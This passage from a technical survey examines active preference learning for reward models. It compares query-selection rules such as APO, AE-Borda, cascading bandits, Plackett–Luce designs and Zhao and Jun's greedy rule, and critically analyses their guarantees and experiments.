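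A weaker objection from Das and colleagues is that Mehta and colleagues measure their method only against the Borda winner, the response with the highest Borda score, while APO is measured against the Condorcet winner, which beats every other response more than half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model both are the response with the highest reward, and Mehta and colleagues define their loss in terms of that reward. The distinction matters only for more general preferences, where Das and colleagues are wrong that a Condorcet winner is always a Borda winner. If response E beats both F and G 51% of the time, and F always beats G, then E is the Condorcet winner, but F has a higher Borda score because it beats a random opponent about 75% of the time and E only 51%.

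Mehta and colleagues recognise that a random opponent is a poor choice when most possible responses are gibberish. For language models they use a different procedure, which their theorem doesn't cover.

### The rules compared

The bounds below leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Pair that gets a label | Goal | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO (Das and colleagues) | The widest in the pool | Small loss at the worst prompt | Loss of order $S^{3/2}d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ | Linear reward with known features; future pairs come from the pool |
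| APPO (Ji and colleagues) | An optimistic response and a random one, if wider than Γ | Low regret for the optimistic response, with few labels | At most about $\kappa^2d^2/\Delta^2$ labels | Linear reward; known Δ and κ; prompts arrive at random |
| One-pass updates (Li and colleagues) | The widest in the pool, with frozen slopes | Small loss averaged over prompts | Loss of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ | As for APO, with λ at least of order d |
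| ODPO (Scheid and colleagues) | Pairs from a G-optimal design, fixed in advance | Small loss at the worst prompt | Loss of order $d/\sqrt T$ | Weights and features of length at most 1; T ≥ d²; whole pool known |
| Design for DPO (Kveton and colleagues) | Pairs from a D-optimal design | Accurate log odds | Worst-case bound on the error in the log odds | Log odds linear in the last layer's weights |
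| AE-Borda (Mehta and colleagues) | An optimistic response and a random one, where the best score is least certain | Small loss at the worst prompt | Loss of order $L_1d/\sqrt T$ for linear scores | Reward and Borda score in the same function class |

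## What can be learned from clicks on lists and from rankings?

Every query in the previous section compares two responses. But people often see longer lists. A search engine shows a page of links, and OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at once. In this section, K is the number of items the learner can choose from and ℓ is the length of the list it shows.

### The cascade model

In the cascade model, a user reads a list from the top, clicks on the first item that attracts them, and stops. Suppose the list has four items and the user clicks on the third. The user rejected the first two, was attracted to the third, and never saw the fourth, so the learner gets three yes/no labels and no information about the fourth. If the user doesn't click, the learner gets four rejections.

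Each item i attracts the user with its own probability $p_i$, independently of the others. A user leaves without clicking only if every item on the list fails to attract them, and by independence the probability of this is the product of the individual failure probabilities. The learner earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is

$$P(\text{click}) = 1-\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{list}}(1-p_i).$$

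The best list contains the ℓ most attractive items, in any order. If a list has four items with attraction probabilities of 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the chance of a click is 55% whatever their order. But the order affects how much the learner finds out, because it changes how many items the user examines. The user examines 2.8 items on average when the most attractive item comes first, and 3.4 when the order is reversed.

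Unlike comparisons, clicks can show whether the best item is good enough, because each label concerns a single item and $p_i$ has a natural zero. The independence assumption is more doubtful. Under the formula, adding a near-copy of an item with $p_i$ = 30% raises the chance of a click from 30% to 51%, but a user who rejected one will almost certainly reject the other.

### Earning clicks while learning

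Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2015), in *Cascading Bandits*, study a learner that wants as many clicks as possible. It shows the ℓ items with the highest upper confidence bounds and then updates its estimates for the items the user examined. If the user has examined item i a total of $s$ times before round $t$, and it attracted them in a share $\hat p_i$ of those cases, the CascadeUCB1 algorithm uses the upper bound

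$$\hat p_i + \sqrt{\frac{1.5\log t}{s}}.$$

CascadeKL-UCB uses the largest q between $\hat p_i$ and 1 that satisfies

$$s\,D(\hat p_i\,\|\,q) \le \log t + 3\log\log t, \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The function D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly yes/no observations show that a rate is p rather than q. If an item attracted 5 of the 100 users who examined it, its upper bound after 1,000 rounds is 37% under CascadeUCB1 and 23% under CascadeKL-UCB. The CascadeKL-UCB bound is tighter because a yes/no label with a probability near 0 has little variance.

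Number the items from most to least attractive, and let $\Delta_i = p_\ell - p_i$ be the gap between item i and the least attractive item on the best list. Over T rounds, the regret of CascadeUCB1 is at most

$$R_T \le \sum_{i=\ell+1}^{K}\frac{12}{\Delta_i}\log T + \frac{\pi^2}{3}K.$$

The sum runs over the K − ℓ items that don't belong on the best list. Ruling out item i takes on the order of $\log T/\Delta_i^2$ observations, and each adds at most about $\Delta_i$ to the regret. The last term covers the rare rounds in which a confidence interval is wrong. The proof uses the fact that a bad item can lose the learner a click only if the user gets far enough to examine it, and then the learner also gets a label on it.

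For CascadeKL-UCB, the leading term is, up to a factor that can be close to 1,

$$\sum_{i=\ell+1}^{K}\frac{\Delta_i\,\big(1+\log(1/\Delta_i)\big)}{D(p_i\,\|\,p_\ell)}\,(\log T+3\log\log T).$$

Kveton and colleagues also prove a lower bound for problems in which ℓ items attract with probability p and the others with probability p − Δ. For any algorithm that learns the best list on every problem reasonably fast,

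$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\log T} \ge \frac{(K-\ell)\,\Delta\,(1-p)^{\ell-1}}{D(p-\Delta\,\|\,p)}.$$

Each of the K − ℓ weak items needs at least about $\log T/D$ observations before the learner can be sure that it is weak. Showing a weak item loses a click only if none of the other ℓ − 1 items attracts the user, which explains the factor $(1-p)^{\ell-1}$. When p = 1/ℓ, this factor is at least 1/e, and the bound for CascadeKL-UCB matches the lower bound up to a constant and a factor of order log(1/Δ).

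The table shows one of their simulated problems. Four of the 16 items each attract 20% of users, the other twelve each attract 5%, and the learner shows 100,000 lists of four. The lower bound on regret is about 110 here, although strictly it applies only as T goes to infinity.

| Regret | CascadeUCB1 | CascadeKL-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 11,100 | about 1,050, without lower-order terms |
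| Simulated, highest upper bound first | 987 | 275 |
| Simulated, lowest upper bound first | 660 | 209 |

Showing the least promising of the chosen items first reduced regret, probably because users then read further down the list. The effect was larger with lists of eight, where the regret of CascadeUCB1 fell from 575 to 181. The theory doesn't explain this, since its bounds don't depend on the order. Kveton and colleagues report that the reversed order helped in every setting, but in one of their 18 comparisons regret rose by less than the noise. They also warn that users may get annoyed if the top items are poor.

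### Sharing clicks between items

These bounds grow in proportion to the number of items, which rules the algorithms out for large catalogues. With 100,000 films and lists of ten, the learner needs 10,000 lists just to show each film once. In *Cascading Bandits for Large-Scale Recommendation Problems*, Zong, Ni and colleagues (2016) assume instead that the attraction probability is linear in known features, $p_i = x_i^\top\theta^*$. Each examined item then gives one noisy linear measurement of $\theta^*$, so a click at position three adds three outer products to the design matrix V.

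Their algorithm CascadeLinUCB shows the ℓ items with the largest values of $x_i^\top\hat\theta + c\,\|x_i\|_{V^{-1}}$, capped at 1. This is the LinUCB rule applied to a list. For features of length at most 1,

$$R_T \le 2c\,\ell\sqrt{\frac{dT\log(1+T\ell/d)}{\log2}}+1, \qquad c = \sqrt{d\log\Big(1+\frac{T\ell}{d}\Big)+2\log(T\ell)}+\|\theta^*\|.$$

The regret is at most of order ℓd√T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on K because the learner estimates only d weights. But it is loose. With d = 20 features, lists of ℓ = 4 items, T = 100,000 rounds and a weight vector of length 1, the bound is about 680,000, although the regret can't exceed 100,000. The bound falls below the number of rounds only after about ten million rounds.

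Zong and colleagues tested CascadeLinTS instead of CascadeLinUCB. CascadeLinTS replaces the upper bounds with weights drawn at random from an approximate posterior, and it has no proven guarantee. The data were reviews of 3,000 restaurants, listening records for 10,000 songs and ratings of about 4,000 films. They built the features from the histories of half the users and simulated clicks from the other half, counting a restaurant as attractive if the user had reviewed it. Real tastes are correlated across items and only roughly linear in the features, so these data violated both assumptions of the theorem.

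CascadeLinTS still did well. With 16 items, its regret was similar to that of a version that runs a separate learner for each position in the list, and on the restaurant data CascadeUCB1 had about twice as much. With the full catalogues, CascadeUCB1's regret was orders of magnitude larger than that of CascadeLinTS. But regret rose when the lists grew from four to eight items, contrary to Kveton and colleagues' finding that longer lists reduce it. Zong and colleagues attribute this to the violated assumptions, since the best possible list improved faster with length than the lists the algorithm learned to show.

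### Users who don't follow the cascade

Kveton and colleagues also tested CascadeKL-UCB on simulated users who might click on an unsatisfying item and read on, or give up halfway down the list. The algorithm treated the last click as a sign of satisfaction. Its regret levelled off in all four settings and was about a third of the regret from using a separate learner for each position.

This is a mild violation, because every item in the simulation was equally likely to satisfy a user who had clicked on it, so the most attractive items were also the most satisfying. A response with a tempting first line and a useless body would be a harder test, since it would attract many clicks despite its poor quality.

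A cascade algorithm can permanently rank items in the wrong order if users don't read lists the way it assumes. In the position-based model, users look at each position with a fixed probability, regardless of the items above it. Suppose they always look at the first position and look at the second half the time. Item X attracts 30% of those who look at it and item Y attracts 20%. If Y is on top, the algorithm records 20% for Y but only 15% for X, because it counts users who never looked at X as having rejected it. It then keeps Y on top and cannot detect the mistake from its data, even though the correct order would get 0.40 clicks per list instead of 0.35.

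Zoghi, Tunys and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models*, designed the BatchRank algorithm to work under both models. It shows every item still in contention equally often, at randomly chosen positions, so that position affects all of them alike. The number of times it shows each item quadruples with each stage, starting at 185 for T = 100,000. When the confidence intervals separate a more attractive group from the rest, the algorithm splits the list between the two groups and continues within each.

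BatchRank's guarantee still requires that items attract users independently and that a lower position never gets more attention than a higher one. On web search queries, it was more robust than CascadeKL-UCB. Like the elimination algorithms for best-arm identification, it works in stages with equal sampling, so its users take part in a designed experiment. It still maximises clicks, which, as Zoghi and colleagues point out, don't directly measure whether users are satisfied.

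### Finding the best list instead of earning clicks

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2020), in *Best Arm Identification for Cascading Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, replace regret minimization with the goal of identifying the ℓ most attractive items with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few lists as possible. The main new difficulty is that the number of labels the learner gets depends on where the user clicks, so their analysis has to bound the random number of items that users examine. They prove an upper bound on the number of lists that their algorithm, CascadeBAI, needs, and a lower bound that shows it is optimal in some regimes.

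If each of the $\ell$ items on a list attracts the user with probability $p$, the user examines $(1-(1-p)^\ell)/p$ of them on average. For a list of four, this is 3.7 items when $p$ = 5%, but only 1.9 when $p$ = 50%. A learner that has narrowed its candidates to good ones therefore gets fewer labels from each list when it has to make the finest distinctions. Someone who pays a labeller can avoid this by asking them to judge every item.

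### Rankings and the Plackett–Luce model

A labeller can also put the whole list in order. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks a favourite from the list, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. At each step, they pick a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If $a_1$ is the top-ranked response and $a_\ell$ the last, then

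$$P(a_1\succ a_2\succ\dots\succ a_\ell) = \prod_{k=1}^{\ell}\frac{e^{r(a_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{\ell}e^{r(a_j)}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For the responses A to D, the labeller puts A first with probability 56%, then B ahead of C and D with probability 47%, then C ahead of D with probability 80%. The labeller therefore gives the correct order only 21% of the time, and the order with B and C swapped 20% of the time.

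How much is a ranking worth in comparisons? Suppose the rewards are nearly equal. A choice among m responses gives each pair among them a weight of 1/m² in the information matrix, while a separate comparison gives its pair a weight of 1/4. Adding up the successive choices, a ranking of ℓ responses carries as much information as

$$2\Big(\ell-1-\frac12-\dots-\frac1\ell\Big)$$

separate comparisons of pairs drawn at random from the list. A ranking of four is worth about 3.8 comparisons instead of six, and a ranking of nine about 12 instead of 36. Treating OpenAI's rankings as up to 36 independent labels would therefore overstate the information in them about threefold, even if labellers followed the model exactly.

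### Choosing which lists to rank

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) considers N questions, each with a list of ℓ answers. The learner may request T rankings and must then order the answers to every question. Its loss is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. Minimizing this loss corresponds to the last of the five goals from the first section, predicting the winner of every pair.

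Their algorithm, Dope (for "D-optimal preference elicitation"), chooses its questions before any answers arrive.

1. For each list i, add up the outer products $zz^\top$ of the feature differences of all its pairs. Call the sum $G_i$.
2. Find the shares $\pi_i$ that maximise the determinant of $V(\pi) = \sum_i\pi_iG_i$.
3. Draw T lists at random according to these shares and have each one ranked.
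4. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood under the Plackett–Luce model, and sort every list by predicted reward.

This is a D-optimal design in which the learner has to buy all the pairs in a list together. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to this case. The same shares also minimise

$$\max_i\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{list }i}\|z\|^2_{V(\pi)^{-1}},$$

and the minimum is again exactly d. The proof works as before, with the trace of $V(\pi)^{-1}G_i$ in place of a single arm's variance. The limit of d(d + 1)/2 also carries over, so with 36 features some optimal design uses at most 666 lists.

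If labellers give a noisy score to every answer instead of a ranking, the design uses the features themselves rather than their differences. With noise of scale 1,

$$\mathbb E[\text{misordered pairs}] \le 2\sum_{\text{pairs}}\exp\Big(-\frac{T\Delta^2}{8d}\Big),$$

where Δ is the reward difference of each pair. With 36 features, ordering a given pair with Δ = 0.2 correctly 95% of the time takes at most about 26,600 scored lists. The largest total squared error on any list is of order d²/T.

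For rankings, Mukherjee and colleagues state the bound

$$\mathbb E[\text{misordered pairs}] \le \sum_{\text{pairs}}\exp\Big(d-\frac{T\Delta^2}{C\,\ell^4d}\Big)$$

for weights and features of length at most 1 and an unspecified constant C. Their proof drops a factor of ℓ(ℓ − 1)/2 when it converts between two scalings of the design matrix. Their bound on the squared error, of order $\ell^6d^2/T$, keeps this factor. Restoring it here would turn ℓ⁴ into ℓ⁶, although nothing changes for ℓ = 2. With either exponent, the guarantee gets weaker as lists get longer, which can't reflect the true difficulty, since a ranking of five answers contains a ranking of any four of them. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence bound they borrowed may be loose in the list length.

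They tested Dope with simulated labellers and averaged the results over 100 runs. The Nectar dataset contains questions with answers from several language models, and the Anthropic dataset has two answers per question. For these two datasets, they fitted weights to the existing feedback and drew new rankings from the Plackett–Luce model with those weights, so the simulated rankings met that model's assumptions exactly.

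| Data | Lists | Features | Queries by the closest rival | Queries by Dope for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 400 lists of 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 lists of 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 lists of 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

On Nectar, Dope's closest rival was Das and colleagues' APO, but the comparison may be unfair to APO. APO works with pairs, so Mukherjee and colleagues split each list of five answers into its ten pairs. If each query then returned only one comparison, as this description suggests, APO received 500 comparisons, while Dope's 150 rankings were worth about 800 comparisons if the answers were nearly tied. Ranking five answers also takes a labeller longer than comparing two.

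The Anthropic result doesn't have this problem, since every query is one comparison. Random selection, APO and a design based on each list's average features performed about equally, and Dope needed less than a third as many labels. Surprisingly, APO did no better, even though its rule is a greedy version of the same design.

A further experiment with pairs tested whether the design should take the slopes of the logistic curve into account. Dope, which ignores them, put 10.7% of pairs in the wrong order. The optimal design, which requires knowing $\theta^*$, got 9.2% wrong. Designs that used an estimate of $\theta^*$ got between 10.3% and 14.2% wrong. Having to estimate the rewards therefore removed most of the possible gain from adapting the design to them.

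### Choosing among trillions of subsets

Dope takes the lists as given. If a prompt has K = 100 candidate answers and a labeller can rank only a few at a time, the learner must also decide which answers to put in each list. There are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 triples and about 17 trillion sets of ten, far too many to give each its own share $\pi_i$.

*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a randomised version of the Frank–Wolfe method. The ordinary method improves a design by repeatedly moving some of the labels to the subset that would increase log det V(π) fastest. This is the subset whose pairs have the largest total variance under the current design. Finding it requires checking every subset.

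Their algorithm, DopeWolfe, draws R subsets at random in each step and moves labels to the best one. It first computes the variance of each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so it can score a subset by adding up the variances of its pairs. A line search then decides how many labels to move. Each step changes V(π) by a matrix of low rank, so the algorithm can update the inverse without recomputing it from scratch. The design also contains few subsets, since each step adds at most one.

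The expected number of steps needed to bring log det V(π) within ε of its maximum is at most of order

$$\max\Big(1,\ \binom K\ell\frac1R\Big)\,\frac1\varepsilon.$$

For sets of ten with R = 100,000, the first factor is about 170 million, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless the random draw includes the single best subset. Usually a very good subset does nearly as well, and Thekumparampil and colleagues didn't see the slowdown in practice. With 161,700 triples, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and about 100 steps were typically enough.

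In tests with simulated rankings, DopeWolfe had a lower ranking loss on all three datasets than subsets chosen at random or by clustering. Two of the tests used a single question with 100 answers, and the third used 30,000 Nectar questions with seven answers each. On Nectar, the reported reduction in the number of rankings needed was about tenfold. DopeWolfe also had a lower loss than random selection at every list length in tests on two datasets that come with a full ranking of the 100 answers to each question. In those tests, the feedback was taken from the stored ranking without error. Longer lists improved the results in both kinds of test, although the factor of ℓ⁴ or ℓ⁶ in the bounds would suggest the opposite.

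### What preference learning takes from click bandits

Dope and DopeWolfe get their guarantees by combining optimal design with a confidence bound for the Plackett–Luce model, and they use no theorem or proof from the work on cascading bandits. Thekumparampil and colleagues cite Zong and colleagues as a precedent for assuming that relevance is linear in features, and Mukherjee and colleagues compare labellers' scores to one kind of click model. Otherwise the connection is only an analogy, since both problems are about learning to rank. Mukherjee and colleagues left the click algorithms out of their experiments because those algorithms only choose which items to show for a query that a user has already made, while Dope's whole task is to choose the queries.

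Like other low-regret data, clicks cover the items unevenly. In the example with 16 items, a good algorithm needs only about 120 observations of each weak item in 100,000 rounds, too few to reliably rank items at 4% and 6%.

Turning such clicks into preference labels can bias the data against items shown higher in the list. A click at position three can be read as a preference for that item over the two above it, but a click on a higher item gives no comparison with the lower ones, because the user never sees them. If X always appears above Y, the data can contain "Y beats X" but never "X beats Y", however much better X is.

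Random ordering solves this exactly, provided that users follow the cascade model. X beats Y when the user skips Y and clicks on X further down, and swapping the two items gives the reverse outcome. The chance that a comparison between them favours X is then

$$\frac{p_X(1-p_Y)}{p_X(1-p_Y)+p_Y(1-p_X)} = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_X}{1-p_X}-\log\frac{p_Y}{1-p_Y}\Big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the log odds of attraction as the reward. However, CascadeUCB1 normally puts the most promising items on top. Once it has learned the correct order, every comparison extracted this way favours the worse item, so a reward model fitted to those comparisons would learn the reverse ranking.

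## Is the most uncertain pair the right one to ask about?

Most of the rules so far look for wide confidence intervals. Zhao and Jun object that a reward model which has to predict the winner of every pair needs only the sign of each reward difference. A wide interval that lies entirely above zero already settles the sign, while a narrow interval that contains zero does not. Take four pairs:

| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Confidence interval | Is the winner settled? |
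|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | No |
| 3 | −0.9 | −1.4 to −0.4 | Yes |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.7 to 0.7 | No |

The widest-interval rule selects pair 1, even though its winner is already known. Labeling pair 1 might still help a little, because the label also narrows the intervals of pairs with similar features.

### Dividing the width by the reward difference

The objection leads to a different optimal design. The estimate gets a pair's sign right whenever its error is smaller than the true reward difference $|z^\top\theta^*|$. For queries fixed in advance, the error is at most $C\|z\|_{H_T^{-1}}$, where C includes the logarithmic factor. If a share $\pi_z$ of the T labels goes to each pair z, then $H_T$ is T times

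$$H(\pi) = \sum_z\pi_z\,\sigma'(z^\top\theta^*)\,zz^\top,$$

so the learner orders every pair correctly once

$$T > C^2\max_z\frac{\|z\|^2_{H(\pi)^{-1}}}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}.$$

Zhao and Jun choose the shares that minimise this maximum, and call the minimum ρ*. A G-optimal design doesn't divide by the reward difference, so it treats a pair with a large difference the same as a near-tie. Zhao and Jun also compare their design with the XY-optimal design, which they write with the reward differences in the denominator. If the arms are pairs, the XY objective compares one pair's reward difference with another's, which isn't useful for a reward model. But if the arms are the responses to one prompt, z is a difference between two arms. Zhao and Jun's objective is then close to that of Soare and colleagues' oracle, except that it covers all pairs instead of only those containing the best response.

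For the four responses A to D, the new design uses about 99% of the labels to compare B with C, whose rewards differ by 0.1. The G-optimal design for pairs splits the labels equally between that pair and A against D, so the new design needs roughly half as many labels.

The idea is older than its use for preferences. Finding the sign of every reward difference is a case of level-set estimation, which means finding where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, in this case zero. Mason, Camilleri and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation*, derived the same ratio of width to distance from the threshold for noisy scores, with a matching lower bound up to logarithms. *Optimal Thresholding Linear Bandit* (2024) also has this ratio in its lower bound, and *Experimental Designs for Heteroskedastic Variance* (2023) treats the same problem when some arms are noisier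 than others. Zhao and Jun, who cite none of the three, contribute the logistic version and its application to preference data.

Mason and colleagues also handle near-ties, which the preference version does not. Zhao and Jun assume that no reward difference is exactly zero, and ρ* grows without limit as the smallest difference shrinks. Mason and colleagues let the user set a tolerance, which replaces any smaller distance in the denominator. With a tolerance of 0.2, the A to D problem would take about a quarter as many labels, and the learner could rank B and C in either order.

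### What the staged algorithm guarantees

The optimal shares depend on $\theta^*$, so a real learner has to work with estimates. Liu and colleagues point out that such designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good these are when the model is a deep network. In the linear case, Zhao and Jun's first algorithm proceeds in rounds:

1. Collect warm-up labels from a G-optimal design. Their number depends on κ.
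2. In round r, use the latest estimate to choose a design that narrows the intervals of all unsettled pairs to a half-width of $2^{1-r}$.
3. Fit the weights to this round's labels alone, and drop every pair whose estimated reward difference exceeds $2^{1-r}$ in size.
4. When no pairs remain, ask all the questions from the rounds a second time, and fit the final reward model to the new answers.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final model orders every pair correctly, and the number of labels is at most of order

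$$\rho^* + \kappa d^2,$$

up to logarithms. Their lower bound says that any algorithm with the same guarantee on every logistic problem needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{8\rho^*}{\kappa}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

labels. Here κ covers only the reward differences in the pool. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the ρ* term is therefore within a factor of κ/8 of the best possible. That is about 7 if reward differences reach 4, and about 2,750 if they reach 10.

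The main obstacle is the other term, which comes from the burn-in condition of Jun and colleagues' interval and has large constants. With 15 features, 100 pairs, reward differences up to 1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 6.5 million labels for the warm-up alone. The learner also has to know κ, or at least a bound on it, before collecting any labels.

Zhao and Jun add the second sample because their interval requires questions that don't depend on the answers. They say many similar bounds have the same requirement, citing Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' 2011 self-normalised bound as their example. This is a mistake, since that bound also holds when questions depend on earlier answers.

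The second sample also seems unnecessary for the stated goal. Zhao and Jun prove that each round's estimate has the right sign for the pairs dropped in that round. The true weights match all of these signs, so a linear program can find weights that match them too, without any new labels. These weights might predict poorly outside the pool, but the theorem doesn't cover that case either.

### The greedy rule

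Their second algorithm is much simpler. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

$$\beta\,\|z\|_{H^{-1}} - |z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where β is the confidence radius. This is the half-width of the interval minus the size of the estimated difference. Zhao and Jun call it the remaining uncertainty, because it measures how much further the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. For the four pairs in the table it is −0.5, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, so the greedy rule picks pair 4. A common heuristic called uncertainty sampling ignores the width and picks the pair whose estimate is closest to zero, which is pair 2.

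This rule also has a predecessor, the "straddle" score, which Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*. The score is 1.96 standard deviations minus the distance of the estimate from the threshold, and both parts matter. On a two-dimensional test function, the straddle score took 106 evaluations to classify 99% of points correctly, while picking the point with the largest variance took 207 and picking at random took 617. Picking the point whose side of the threshold was most in doubt had not reached 99% after 10,000 evaluations, because this rule kept selecting points on the same stretch of boundary.

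To show the greedy rule's advantage over the widest-interval rule, Zhao and Jun use d pairs that each measure a separate weight. All the reward differences are 1 except the last, which is a small ε. The widest-interval rule cycles through the pairs almost evenly, and since the last pair needs about 1/ε² labels, the total is of order d/ε². The greedy rule stops asking about each easy pair after a roughly constant number of labels, so its total is of order d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the widest-interval rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule 200, up to constants and logarithms. With the constants from their proof and δ = 5%, the totals are about 9.7 million and 173,000.

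But the proof leaves out the burn-in condition. As stated for 100 features, the condition requires about 61,000 labels on every easy pair, which raises the greedy total to about 6.1 million and removes most of the advantage. In this example, each pair involves only one weight, so the interval can be applied to each weight separately, which reduces the requirement to about 3,400 labels per easy pair. The staged algorithm's guarantee is weaker, since ρ* is about 900 here but κd² is about 51,000, even before the guarantee's large constants are included.

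How much could any such rule save? The example gives a factor of about d/2, and for noisy scores no example can give more than d. Under a G-optimal design V, every pair has a variance of at most d, which is equivalent to

$$(v^\top z)^2 \le d\;v^\top V v \quad\text{for every vector } v.$$

Averaging this over the pairs of any other design V′ gives $v^\top V'v \le d\,v^\top Vv$. So no design can make any pair's variance less than 1/d of its variance under the G-optimal design. (With comparisons, accounting for the logistic slopes could add a further factor of up to κ/4.) The improvement approaches a factor of d only if the close pairs all point in a few directions, and there is no improvement if every direction contains a near-tie.

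### Do the greedy rule's intervals hold?

The theorem that Zhao and Jun cite for their intervals doesn't justify using them in the greedy algorithm, because the greedy rule chooses each question using $\hat\theta$, which depends on all the earlier answers. Zhao and Jun carefully avoid this dependence in the staged algorithm, but they use the same interval in the greedy one.

The mistake matters more for the greedy rule than for the widest-interval rule. Suppose the true reward difference is 0.1, but nine of the first ten answers favour the worse response. The estimated difference is then −2.2, and with Bryan and colleagues' multiplier of 1.96 the interval runs from about −4.3 to −0.1. The greedy rule would treat the pair as settled and select others, whereas the widest-interval rule would select it again, since ten labels leave a wide interval whatever the answers were.

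The obvious fix is to use Das and colleagues' adaptive confidence set. Its radius is larger by a factor of about √d, so reaching the same certainty takes about d times as many labels. When slopes don't matter, the greedy rule can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of d, so the wider radius offsets even its largest possible gain. A learner that ranks pairs by their width in V can keep the narrower interval, so a greedy rule that uses the general-purpose adaptive interval has no proven advantage over it. Working in stages avoids this trade-off, and in the example with separate weights, an interval that holds for every possible number of labels adds only a logarithm.

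The greedy rule can still choose good questions. A project with a fixed budget uses the intervals only to rank pairs, and a ranking can be useful even if the intervals cover the truth less often than their stated confidence level. But because coverage may fall short, the project shouldn't treat every interval excluding zero as a reason to stop early.

### Zhao and Jun's experiments

The main test of the greedy rule uses Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Zhao and Jun took features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained only a linear reward on top, and requested labels in batches of 50. They compared the greedy rule with five others, including random selection, uncertainty sampling, a greedy D-optimal design and Das and colleagues' APO. The greedy rule was consistently the most accurate on held-out pairs, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The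 D-optimal rule did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This is roughly what one would expect, since each of these two rules uses half of the greedy score.

The dataset has one stored label per pair, so asking again about a close pair would return the same answer. The experiment therefore can't test the theory's central prediction, that near-ties are worth asking about repeatedly. It tests whether a variety of close-looking pairs makes good training data, which is arguably the more practical question.

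They also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 1,000 new prompts, and had two larger reward models score the choices. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at all three budgets, with its smallest lead over the D-optimal rule, but some of the confidence intervals include zero.

Zhao and Jun tested the staged algorithm on 100 generated pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had reward differences between about 0.6 and 1. The other forty had differences below 0.1 and, apart from a small component along $\theta^*$, all pointed along one shared direction. The staged algorithm should do best on this kind of problem. With both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, it settled more pairs than any other method tested. Uncertainty sampling was far behind because it used its labels on the shared direction.

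They ran a different version from the one in the theorem. It used 75 warm-up labels instead of 6.5 million, fitted the weights to all the labels together and skipped the second sample. They also scored it by the share of pairs whose estimated interval excluded zero, although they knew the true order and could have measured the share ordered correctly. Those intervals have no guarantee on adaptively collected data, so the result is weaker than it looks.

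### When close pairs get unreliable answers

All of this assumes that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model on close pairs, where labels are most informative under the model. People's labels on these pairs may be less reliable than the model predicts. They may stop reading carefully, or pick the longer response because nothing else separates the two.

Suppose labellers guess at random a share g of the time on close pairs. The information in each label is then multiplied by (1 − g)². With g = 40%, a label on a near-tie carries no more information than a careful label on a pair whose rewards differ by 2.2. At about that level of guessing, the learner in the running example can order B and C with the fewest labels by comparing A with B and B with D instead of B with C. C never appears in these comparisons, so the ordering would depend entirely on the linear model.

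A consistent bias is worse than guessing. B's reward exceeds C's by 0.1, but suppose C is longer, and length adds 0.2 to how good it seems. Labellers then prefer B only 47.5% of the time, and more labels make the learner more confident in the wrong order. The same bias would hardly matter for A against D. A rule that seeks out near-ties therefore collects its labels where a small bias is most likely to reverse the answer. (Some methods for language models do the opposite and select pairs with large quality differences, which the next section covers.)

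Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build unreliable answers into the model itself. They represent the user as a point w in the same space as the items, and the user prefers whichever item is nearer. The user perceives each squared distance with an error whose standard deviation is $\sigma_0$ times the squared distance. The chance of preferring item p to item q is

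$$\sigma\left(\frac{\|w-q\|^2-\|w-p\|^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\|w-q\|^4+\|w-p\|^4}}\right).$$

To see the effect, place the two items at equal distances on either side of the learner's estimate, and suppose the user is really 1 unit away, towards p. With $\sigma_0 = 0.3$:

| Distance of each item from the estimate | Chance that the user picks p |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 71% |

Answers are unreliable when the items are very similar or very different. If the noise level were constant, answers would become more reliable as the items became more different.

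Their learner picks the query whose answer should reveal most about w. The best pair is centred on the current estimate, lies along the direction of greatest uncertainty, and has a moderate distance between its items. The learner therefore still chooses pairs in which it gives each item a 50% chance of being preferred, as Zhao and Jun's greedy rule tends to, but it avoids pairs that are nearly identical or have too little in common. Two responses can be very different and still have equal rewards, and such a pair may be easier to judge than two responses that are nearly identical.

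As the learner becomes more certain, it chooses items that are closer together. The model assumes that the error shrinks with the distance between them, so the answers stay just as reliable. This assumption is optimistic, because real readers surely reach a point where they can't tell two responses apart.

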